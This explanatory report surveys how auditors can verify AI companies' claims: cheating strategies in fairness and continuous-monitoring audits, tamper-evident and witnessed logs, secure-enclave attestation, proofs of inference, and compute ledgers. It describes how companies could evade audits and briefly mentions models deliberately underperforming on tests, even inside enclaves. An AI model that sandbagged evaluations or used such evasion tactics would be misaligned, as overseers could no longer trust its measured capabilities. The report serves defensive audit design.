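The share of altered answers doubles in these results because the company removes its whole gap instead of half of it, to be as sure as possible of passing. The larger candidate set doesn't cause the doubling, since hiding the same gap in twice as many questions takes about twice as many changes. That leaves the share unchanged, and detection depends on the share. For race, erasing a gap of 0.164 in a smaller group of 947 people takes 156 changes, which matches the table. A bolder company could make half as many changes and aim for the limit itself. The check questions would then catch it no more often than in an ordinary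 audit, but it would fail the fairness test about half the time by chance in the sampling. Either way, the company is worse off than when it knows the questions.

The cryptography takes little time and data. Fetching one answer took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data for a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. For an 8-gibibyte database, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude preparation, and the company also has to run its model on every candidate question.

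A company can still falsify its answers to the whole candidate set, because it knows what the set contains. Only the check questions would expose this, so the auditor still needs an independent source. If the answers to the check questions come from the company's public service, the audit is again a two-source comparison, except that the company no longer knows where to concentrate its changes.

### When the company reports again and again

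Under continuous monitoring, a company can also choose when to cheat. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure, such as the share of harmful posts it removes in time, in each of twelve rounds. The auditor learns the true figure in every round they audit, so the simulation leaves out the problem of finding a second source and tests only what a company can hide through timing and the choice of data.

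The simulated company has five ways to cheat:

- It reports figures that are two rounds old.
- It adds five percentage points to the true figure.
- It makes five estimates and reports the highest.
- It cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 when the true figure is below 40%, and adds five points.
- It adds five points only in rounds that the auditor won't check.

The company cuts the sample because the auditor allows for sampling error. Suppose the true figure is 35% and the company reports 40%. With 1,000 cases, the auditor accepts a difference of up to 3.0 points and catches the lie. With 100 cases, the margin grows to 9.6 points, and the same lie passes even if the auditor checks every round. Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases.

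A minimum sample does nothing about lies in rounds that nobody audits. Burnat and Davidson also try a policy in which the auditor starts with two rounds and checks every later round if it finds a gap of more than four points. A company that is honest whenever the auditor looks never triggers the extra checks. Choosing the rounds at random doesn't help either if the auditor announces the dates in advance.

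Keeping the dates secret does help. If the auditor secretly picks four of the twelve rounds and recognises any false figure in them, a company that lies in one round has a one-in-three chance of being caught. The chance rises to about 75% if it lies in three rounds, and to 100% if it lies in nine or more.

A regulator can use the simulation to see which tricks a given audit policy would miss, but not to estimate how common those tricks are, because Burnat and Davidson didn't fit it to real platforms.

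### From yes-or-no decisions to general-purpose models

Apart from the continuous-monitoring benchmark, these experiments all measure the fairness of models that make yes-or-no decisions. A general-purpose model writes text or carries out tasks, and auditors often care more about whether it can do something dangerous.

The reasoning behind the impossibility result still applies, because it requires only that the company control the answers and know the questions and the pass mark. For instance, an AI company that recognises the auditor's account could switch on filters that ordinary customers don't have. If the auditor has no other source, a clean report is no better evidence than the lender's.

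Comparing channels is harder with text. A general-purpose model often gives different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch means little, and the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the auditor sends 200 dangerous requests through the audit interface and another 200 through ordinary paid accounts. If the model refuses 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance would easily explain a difference between 95% and 93%. Even a real difference may have an innocent cause, such as different settings for different countries or an update between the two tests.

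An auditor can't make the comparison for a model that only the company's own staff use, because there are no customers to pose as. The auditor would need other proof that the model under audit is the one in use.

Secret right answers help with only some questions. An auditor knows that a compliant model should refuse to help someone make a nerve agent. But nobody outside the company knows how well a new model should do on a test of hacking skills, so a low score could reflect the model's real ability, staging by the company, or deliberate underperformance by the model.

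Godinot and colleagues write that their method works for any type of model, and for other measures as long as the auditor can calculate how far one changed answer can move the result. Averages over many questions meet this condition, and each answer moves them only slightly. The auditor is in a much worse position when testing whether a model will ever give working instructions for a weapon, because one such answer can decide the result. If the model gave only one, the company would have to change just that answer, and 20 disguised checks among 400 questions would catch the change about 5% of the time.

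Private retrieval also requires the company to answer a fixed list of questions in advance. It therefore suits a standard set of test questions but not red-teaming, where the tester reads each answer before choosing the next question.

An AI company could also repeat what Meta did in Japan by training its model to refuse the questions in well-known safety tests. Users who asked those questions would get the same refusals as the auditor, so the auditor would find no mismatch between the two channels, though the model might still comply with reworded versions of the same requests. An auditor can check for this by rewriting the published questions, keeping the new versions secret and comparing the refusal rates on the two sets.

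## How can altered or missing logs be detected?

Suppose a company's computing cluster runs eight jobs in a day, and the third is an undisclosed training run. The cluster's software writes one record per job. Before the auditor arrives, somebody edits record 3 so that the job looks like customer traffic. In an ordinary log file, the edit may leave no trace. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

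A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short value called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. An auditor who received a record's hash on the day it was logged can hash the record again a year later and check whether the two hashes match.

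In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody edits record 3, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 4. But the company can hide the edit by recomputing the hashes from record 4 onwards, unless an outsider already holds one of those hashes.

In a chained log, each record can expose a change to the one before it, but no record follows the last one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 AI agent actions, without repairing the chain. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the last record.

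### Keys that change

A secret key makes it harder for an attacker to repair the chain after tampering with it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a chain in which nobody can compute a valid hash without the key. In trials on ten-record logs, the chain exposed all 500 tampering attempts, which used five different methods. The attackers in these trials didn't have the key, but an intruder who takes over the logging machine would probably find it there.

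In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee, and also Schneier and Kelsey, proposed changing the key as the log grows. A simple version works like this:

1. The logger starts with a first key and gives a copy to an outside party.
2. It uses this key to compute a check value for record 1.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key.
4. It repeats this for every record.

An intruder who breaks in after record 5 finds only the sixth key. They can forge new records, but they can't run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, so they can't rewrite the first five records. The outside party can compute every key from the first one and check the whole log. The intruder can still cut records off the end, so the outside party also needs to know how many there should be.

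Changing a log's keys over time protects it against an attacker who gains access later, but does little against a company that plans to cheat from the start, because the company can keep a copy of the first key. An auditor who doesn't trust the company needs it to hand over hashes of the log as the log is written.

### One hash for the whole log

A Merkle tree reduces a long list of hashes to a single one, called the root. Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to use such trees efficiently for logs that keep growing. For the eight jobs, the company first hashes each record to get h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

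- h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
- h12 and h34 give h1234, while h56 and h78 give h5678.
- h1234 and h5678 give the root.

The root is a commitment to all eight records. An edit to record 3 changes h3, which changes h34, h1234 and finally the root.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the record hasn't changed since the company committed to it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records. For a log of a million records, the proof would need about 20 hashes.

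The company can also prove that it has only added records. Suppose the auditor received the root h1234 after the fourth job. At the end of the day, the company supplies h5678, and the auditor checks that combining it with h1234 gives the new root. If the company had rewritten record 3 after the fourth job, the result would not match.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, a Merkle tree for every 100 records also exposed the changes to the last record.

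### Why a log needs witnesses

A company can still keep two trees. For example, it could tell the tax authority that record 3 is a training run, to claim a research credit, and tell the AI auditor that the same record is customer traffic. Each would receive a root and valid proofs, so they would have to compare roots to discover that they had been shown different histories.

The designers of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, recognised this problem in 2013. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) explains that they wanted readers to exchange the roots they had received, but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues supplied a method that requires independent witnesses to sign each root before readers accept it. A witness is an outside party that stores or signs commitments so that a log's owner can't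 show different versions of the log to different people.

Protection against conflicting roots depends on how many witness signatures readers require. Suppose there are five witnesses, and an honest one never signs two conflicting roots. If readers require four signatures per root, two conflicting roots need eight, so at least three witnesses must sign both. If readers require only three, one dishonest witness is enough. Witnesses can sign roots without reading the records, so their signatures don't show that the records are true.

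A company can also publish its roots on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same version. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked logs, each with two internally consistent histories. Checking the hash chain and the Merkle tree exposed none of the forks, but comparing the logs with the published roots exposed all ten. They estimate that publishing one root per 100 records would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

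The company can rewrite a record until it commits to a root that covers it. If it logs one record per second and commits to one root per 100 records, it has up to 100 seconds to change a record. Even daily roots would be useful against a hidden training run that lasts for weeks, because the company would have to start falsifying records on the first day, before it knew what the auditor would ask about.

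### Who can still falsify a record?

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes four grades of evidence for audits of AI agents. It defines each grade by the strongest adversary whose tampering would still be detectable. In the table, the provider is the company that supplies the agent, the operator runs it, and the host owns the machines.

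| Grade | Evidence | Who can still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator, the host and the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator, the host and the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log, with roots that outside witnesses hold | A provider that invents a record before committing to it |
| 3 | Records made under attestation | Somebody who compromises the protected hardware or the keys behind its signed statements |

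An audit's evidence gets the same grade as the lowest-graded record its conclusion depends on. If the conclusion depends on nine attested records and one ordinary log, the evidence is grade 1.

Grade 1 helps somewhat when the AI agent is the audited party, because the agent can't edit the log. But when an AI company is audited, it is usually the provider, operator and host, so grade 1 gives no protection against it. Grade 2 is the first grade that restricts the company, but only after the company has committed to a record, so it could still label a training run as customer traffic when the job starts.

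Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that each grade exposes all the tampering that the grade below exposes, and more. This is true of the kinds of tampering they list, but their list doesn't include leaving an event out. For example, attested records of seven jobs don't show whether an eighth job ran on other machines.

### Alteration, omission and invention

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three faults in a record: a changed entry, a missing entry and an entry for something that never happened. A hash chain exposes any of these faults only if someone introduces it by tampering with the log after the logger wrote it.

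The researchers tested this with a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Zhao proves that better sealing can't reveal omitted events. The proof compares two cases. In the first, the log is complete and accurate, and there are no violations. In the second, one forbidden action also took place, but the company never logged it and no independent record shows it. The log, its signatures and the witnesses' roots are the same in both cases, so an auditor who accepts the log in the first case must also accept it in the second.

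Omissions can be unintentional. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with one model, Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls, even though they looked complete.

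Reading records closely is a poor way to detect alterations. In one experiment, researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether the records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

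Checking the harness's record against a second record worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. With so few unaltered records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

The ledger was trustworthy because the researchers controlled the environment. A company that ran both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly, so an auditor might ask the provider for its copies instead. That wouldn't help if the audited company ran its own AI model, because it would also be the provider.

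### Checks for missing records

Sequence numbers expose some missing records. If record 56 is followed by record 58, somebody has probably deleted record 57. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a format for AI decision records that numbers every entry. A witness signs the latest number and hash together with the length of the chain, so the company can't secretly delete the latest records. But an event that never reaches the logger leaves no gap, because it never gets a number.

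A heartbeat is a short entry that the logger writes at fixed intervals, even when nothing else happens. If heartbeats should appear every minute but three hours of them are missing, either the logger was off or somebody removed the records. Witnesses need to receive roots during those hours, or the company could fill the gap later. Somebody also has to notice when a root is late, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that delayed publication calls for an outside watcher. Heartbeats don't reveal a job that bypasses a working logger.

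An auditor has to compare the log with an independent source to find events that were never logged. In another version of Zhao's email example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the sender undetermined until another record shows who sent the email.

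The auditor finds omissions by looking for each of the gateway's emails in the agent's log. The reverse check, from log to gateway, finds invented emails.

The auditor may have to use a sample. If a share p of the events in the independent source is missing from the log, and the auditor checks n events chosen at random from that source,

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An auditor can detect missing log entries by sampling events from another source and checking whether each one is in the log. If 1% of events are missing from the log, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling from the log itself cannot reveal missing events, because every event in the sample is in the log.

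These figures assume that the independent source recorded every event. If half of the events missing from the log were also missing from that source, a sample of 300 would find a gap only about 78% of the time.

Sampling is also a bad way to look for a single hidden event, such as an undisclosed training run. If one job in 100,000 is missing, the auditor has to check 95,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Matching every large job and sampling only the small ones is better.

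### Intact records of only part of the activity

A company might export its job log with a tool that stops after 10,000 rows. The hash and signatures of the exported file would be correct, but the auditor wouldn't see any later jobs.

A later version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper adds a rule for such cases, which Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn proposed. Each record that a conclusion depends on must declare its scope:

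- whether the observation finished
- which population it was drawn from
- what was excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

If the scope is missing, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the part that was observed, whatever the record's grade.

The rule came from Certisyn's monitoring of public web pages. The company observed 3,413 addresses a total of 4,734 times and excluded 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the tool returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The other eight exceeded the limit after decompression. A hash of a truncated page is valid only for the part the tool read.

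Checking a page's length can miss changes to its content. Certisyn found 298 pages whose hash changed between observations, and 294 of them still had the same number of bytes. The company was measuring its own system and looked at web pages, so its figures show that the problem exists but not how often it affects AI audits.

Abak's format has a similar signed field stating what a record does and doesn't cover. The company fills in this field itself and can lie, but the signed statement is useful evidence if the lie is discovered. For example, if a company declares that its log covers all its clusters and the auditor later finds one that is missing from it, the company can't claim that the log was never meant to include that cluster.

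### Three logging systems for AI agents

The overhead of sealing logs seems low enough for most uses. Besides Agent Flight Recorder and NovaFabric, *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports measurements for a system that checks each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record of it.

| Source | Design | Measured cost or limit | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle trees and roots on a public blockchain | Median of 48 microseconds per record, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes, against 272 | Actions that bypass the recorder; false records written after an intruder takes over |
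| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | A signed package for each run, with a trusted timestamp and a witnessed Merkle log | At most 61.6 uploads per second in a test with 314 machines; the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds | Kinds of event that it doesn't capture; false packages signed by whoever holds the key |
| *Auditable Agents* | A check before each action, with signed and hash-chained records | Less than 10 milliseconds per action | A full account of who gave the original order when agents delegate tasks |

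The overhead figures aren't directly comparable, since they measure different operations, and Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic data. Still, delays of a few milliseconds hardly matter when an agent waits seconds for a model to reply.

Completeness is the harder problem. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or through its standard tool interface, but it averaged only 65% for completeness when Seyedkazemi Ardebili counted every kind of evidence that ten test scenarios required. It is also designed never to delay the agent, so it drops or summarises events under a stated policy when local storage is full.

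That choice makes sense for a company that wants its agents to keep working, but it creates a risk for auditors because the company could overload the logger to get rid of awkward records. A system that checks each action before it runs could refuse any action it can't record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running this check under attestation, which would make it harder to bypass, but they haven't built such a system.

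### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The EU delayed this requirement in 2026, and it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. A company could therefore comply with automatic logs that it can edit itself, which would be grade 1 evidence. The article also concerns high-risk systems, so an auditor probably couldn't use it to obtain the job records of a cluster used to train a general-purpose model.

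Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging was in final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

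## Can hardware and cryptography replace trust in the company's records?

A sealed log can still contain false records, so an auditor also needs evidence that doesn't require trusting the company. That evidence could come from a device the company can't manipulate or from a mathematical proof about the computation.

### A sensor on someone else's land

Arms-control engineers faced a similar problem when they planned sensors to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Each sensor would stand in the country under inspection, the host, and send readings to the other side, the monitor. The host had to be sure that the sensor sent only the agreed readings, and the monitor had to be sure that the host hadn't forged them. In an AI audit the company is the host, and it worries that the auditor's equipment will leak its model weights.

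Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a solution with two keys in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key, and the host gets a second key that only decrypts, so it can read each message before forwarding it but can't forge one. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for the international monitoring network.

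Simmons also found that whoever builds the sensor can cheat the host. In two signature schemes, the signer picks a fresh random number for each signature, and the builder can replace that number with a hidden message. The host sees a valid signature, and only somebody who knows the secret key can read the message. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery to a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, when ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

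If an auditor's sensor in a data centre signed one reading per second and hid 256 bits in each signature, it would leak about 2.8 megabytes a day. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so stealing it this way would take almost 200 years, but a single signature could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

In 1988 Simmons presented what he considered a complete solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. It chains two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Forging data undetected would require all the parties to collude. However, Simmons assumed that a working sensor already existed and that any cheating would involve its data. For AI audits, the sensor is the harder part because it has to establish what code a chip is running.

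### Attestation

Attestation is the nearest thing to such a sensor. It usually relies on a secure enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model without showing the auditor the weights or the company the tests:

1. The enclave starts, and the hardware hashes its firmware and software.
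2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. The hardware signs the hashes and the enclave's public key with a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip.
3. The company and the auditor check this signature with the hardware vendor's public key, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
4. The company encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the tests.
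5. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the tests.
6. It releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. They compressed the model to four bits per parameter to fit it into an Amazon enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

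The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. At 1.84 tokens per second, it needed about 15 hours for work that the GPU did in eight minutes. Much of the extra cost came from the enclave's lack of a GPU, since the same job cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, but in 2025 such an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

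If the company also serves its customers from enclaves, each answer can carry a signed statement that links it to the audited model. This would close the gap between the model that the auditor tests and the one that customers use. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) do something similar for skills, the packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. Their loader compares each skill with the audited version before an agent uses it. It caught every local change in their tests and added at most half a millisecond of local checking. They assume that an attacker can't replace the loader. An AI company under audit could replace it, so the auditor would need attestation for the loader as well.

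A valid attestation shows that code with a certain hash ran on a model with a certain hash. It doesn't show that the code is safe or that the tests are any good, and a model can still underperform on purpose inside an enclave. An attestation also reveals nothing about machines that never produce one.

Researchers published physical attacks on secure enclaves in 2025. Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves are not designed to resist such attacks. This limit may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but the company under audit may own the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access, so these attacks weaken their security argument.

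Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware, which makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two vendors' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that both are broken, which is necessary to fake the result, is 0.25%. The chance that at least one is broken, which is enough to steal the model, is 9.75%.

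### Proofs instead of trusted chips

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on a chip vendor. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) applies such proofs to audits. The company and its users agree on a question, such as whether a certain book is in the training data. The company runs a program that answers the question and proves that the program ran on the same weights and data used in training. Anyone can check the proof later.

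Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication. If the company claims that A × B = C, the auditor can pick a random vector r and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while this check takes three million.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the company claims a product C that has 51 instead of 50. If the auditor picks r = (1, 2), then A(Br) is (63, 143) but Cr is (63, 145), which shows that C is wrong. Modern proof systems use related random checks on every step of a model, even when the auditor can't see the matrices.

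The models that proof systems can handle have grown quickly. zkLLM (2024) handled up to 13 billion parameters, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves replies from models with about 32 billion. The largest so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

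| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens per second |
| Overhead | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

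Sable has the lower reported overhead, but the two figures have different baselines. Solberg measures the overhead of proving against his own software for running the same integer version of the model, while Anthropic measures it against standard software that runs the model faster. A Sable proof also covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words. FlashProve's main benchmark checks only one generated token per request, and its proofs don't cover random choice.

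Simmons's host would object to Sable because Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 replies, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve reveals the architecture and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

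Proving every reply would be impractical with an overhead of 70 times or more, but an auditor needs only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about two and a half hours. If the auditor picks the requests after the company has answered them, the company can't know in advance which replies it will have to prove. This would catch a company that gives customers a different model from the one it showed the auditor.

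### The model in the proof has to be the model in use

Both systems prove the arithmetic of an integer version of the model. Companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, where small rounding differences can change the next token. In Solberg's tests, the most likely token differed between the integer version of one model and the original at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, it differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

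Such differences add up over a reply. If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. An honest company that serves the ordinary version therefore couldn't pass an exact check of its replies. It would have to serve the integer version, or the auditor would have to accept a looser check that leaves more room for substitution.

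*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking a random sample of the computation to prove that ordinary floating-point replies were computed correctly, within set rounding limits. The chance of detection follows the same formula as for sampled log entries. If 50% of the computation is wrong and the auditor samples 105 blocks, a single attempt has a 1 in 2^105 chance of escaping detection. Song allows for up to 2^64 attempts before the company submits a proof, which raises that chance to about 1 in 2^41, or roughly one in two trillion.

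The weak point is the default limit of 50%, which lets a company get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song's design is also far less mature than FlashProve. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and the mathematical argument that this version hides the company's secrets is incomplete.

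Song points out that the proof shows only that the company holds a valid record of the computation, not which chip did the work. Like FlashProve and Sable, the method can tie a reply to a committed model, but it can't show that the model is safe or that the company has no other models.

### Repeating the work

An auditor with the model's weights can run part of the work again. The company supplies the prompt, the reply and the random seed, and the auditor checks whether the model produces the same reply. If a rerun costs about as much as the original computation, rerunning 1% of the replies adds about 1% to the computing bill, compared with 72% to 94% for proving the same replies with FlashProve.

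The comparison has to allow for rounding differences, since results vary with the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, uses a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the auditor checks whether a rerun gives roughly the same fingerprint. A small enough change to the model may pass as rounding error.

Song objects that customers of a closed model can't repeat the work because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. This objection has little force for an auditor at AAL-3, who has full access to the model and could get the instructions and seed. When several parties repeat the work and disagree, the known methods for settling the dispute assume that at least one of them is honest.

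*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter check, in which the company commits to all the internal values of a run and the verifier checks those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker, because a single check can miss a false value outside the checked path.

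### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training is meant to show that a model's weights came from a stated training procedure and committed data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model tested (0.125 billion parameters) and 130.6 seconds for the largest (13 billion). Checking the proof took less than half a second.

Proving a whole training run this way would be impractical. Training on a trillion tokens covers almost two billion stretches of 512 tokens, and proving them one after another, at 130.6 seconds each, would take about 8,000 years. The auditor therefore has to check a random sample, which would reveal a procedure that was wrong in many places but would probably miss a few poisoned documents.

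An auditor with full access can also repeat parts of the training. The company saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later copy. Both methods cover only training runs the company has disclosed.

### A compute ledger with errors

Compute accounting is the way to look for undisclosed runs. In the earlier example, 0.4 million chip-hours were unexplained, which appeared to rule out a hidden run of 1 million chip-hours only because the calculation treated every figure as exact.

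The auditor can check the training entry against the size of the declared run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

chip-hours = 6 × parameters × tokens / (peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600),

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Suppose the company declares a model with 200 billion parameters and 7.2 trillion tokens of training data. Its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% utilisation. The declared run then takes 6 million chip-hours, which matches the company's records.

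None of these figures is exact. The table adds a plausible standard error, the typical size of a mistake, to each entry.

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Declared training | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Serving customers | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Idle time and repairs | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Unexplained | 0.4 | 0.44 |

If the errors are independent, the last error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others. The auditor can then be only 95% confident that the unexplained time is below 1.12 million chip-hours (0.4 + 1.645 × 0.44), so a hidden run of 1 million chip-hours is still possible.

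The same error determines the smallest run that the auditor can reliably detect. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can catch a hidden run 95% of the time only if the run uses at least 2 × 1.645 × 0.44 million, or about 1.4 million, chip-hours, which is about 2 × 10^24 operations. For a company with 100,000 chips and the same percentage errors, this rises to 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the training computation threshold of 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

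A longer audit raises the limit further. Over six months, the limit for the smaller company would be about 3 million chip-hours if the errors were independent from one period to the next, but 6.3 million if the auditor made the same mistake in every period.

A dishonest company can also introduce errors deliberately. If it declares 40% utilisation but achieves 44%, it finishes the declared run in 5.45 million chip-hours and has 0.55 million left for something else, while the ledger still balances. The auditor can reduce this risk by repeating a short stretch of the training on the company's chips and measuring the speed.

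Even a perfect ledger misses chips that aren't in the inventory. Sales and delivery records may reveal some of them, but not rented chips that the cloud provider helps to hide.

### When the chip itself is compromised

Attestation starts from a root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the signing key and takes the first measurement. Anyone who controls it can sign the hash of approved software while the chip runs something else. Every record that relies on the signature is then false, but the auditor sees only valid signatures. Ghanem and Al-Bander explicitly assume that nobody has compromised the root of trust.

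Auditors who take chips apart to look for tampering destroy them, so they can check only a sample. A small sample can be enough to detect a large hidden run, because such a run needs many chips. To hide 1.4 million chip-hours over 1,000 hours, a company with 10,000 chips would have to tamper with about 1,400 of them. A random sample of 20 has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. If auditors recognise a tampered chip only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to 77%. They also have to pick the chips from running machines and take them away immediately, or the company could swap them.

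If the manufacturer built a flaw into every chip, any chip in the sample would contain it, but the inspectors would have no clean chip for comparison. Taking chips apart can't reveal that a signing key was stolen, because a thief can use a copy of the key elsewhere to sign false statements.

### What auditors can use in 2026

Of these methods, recomputation seems closest to routine use, because it needs access to the model and its records but no special chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects such access only at AAL-3, which it considers very difficult to reach today.

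FlashProve's code is public, but Ticong reports that Anthropic describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. The protocol has a security proof written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the proof doesn't automatically cover the fast software that people would use.

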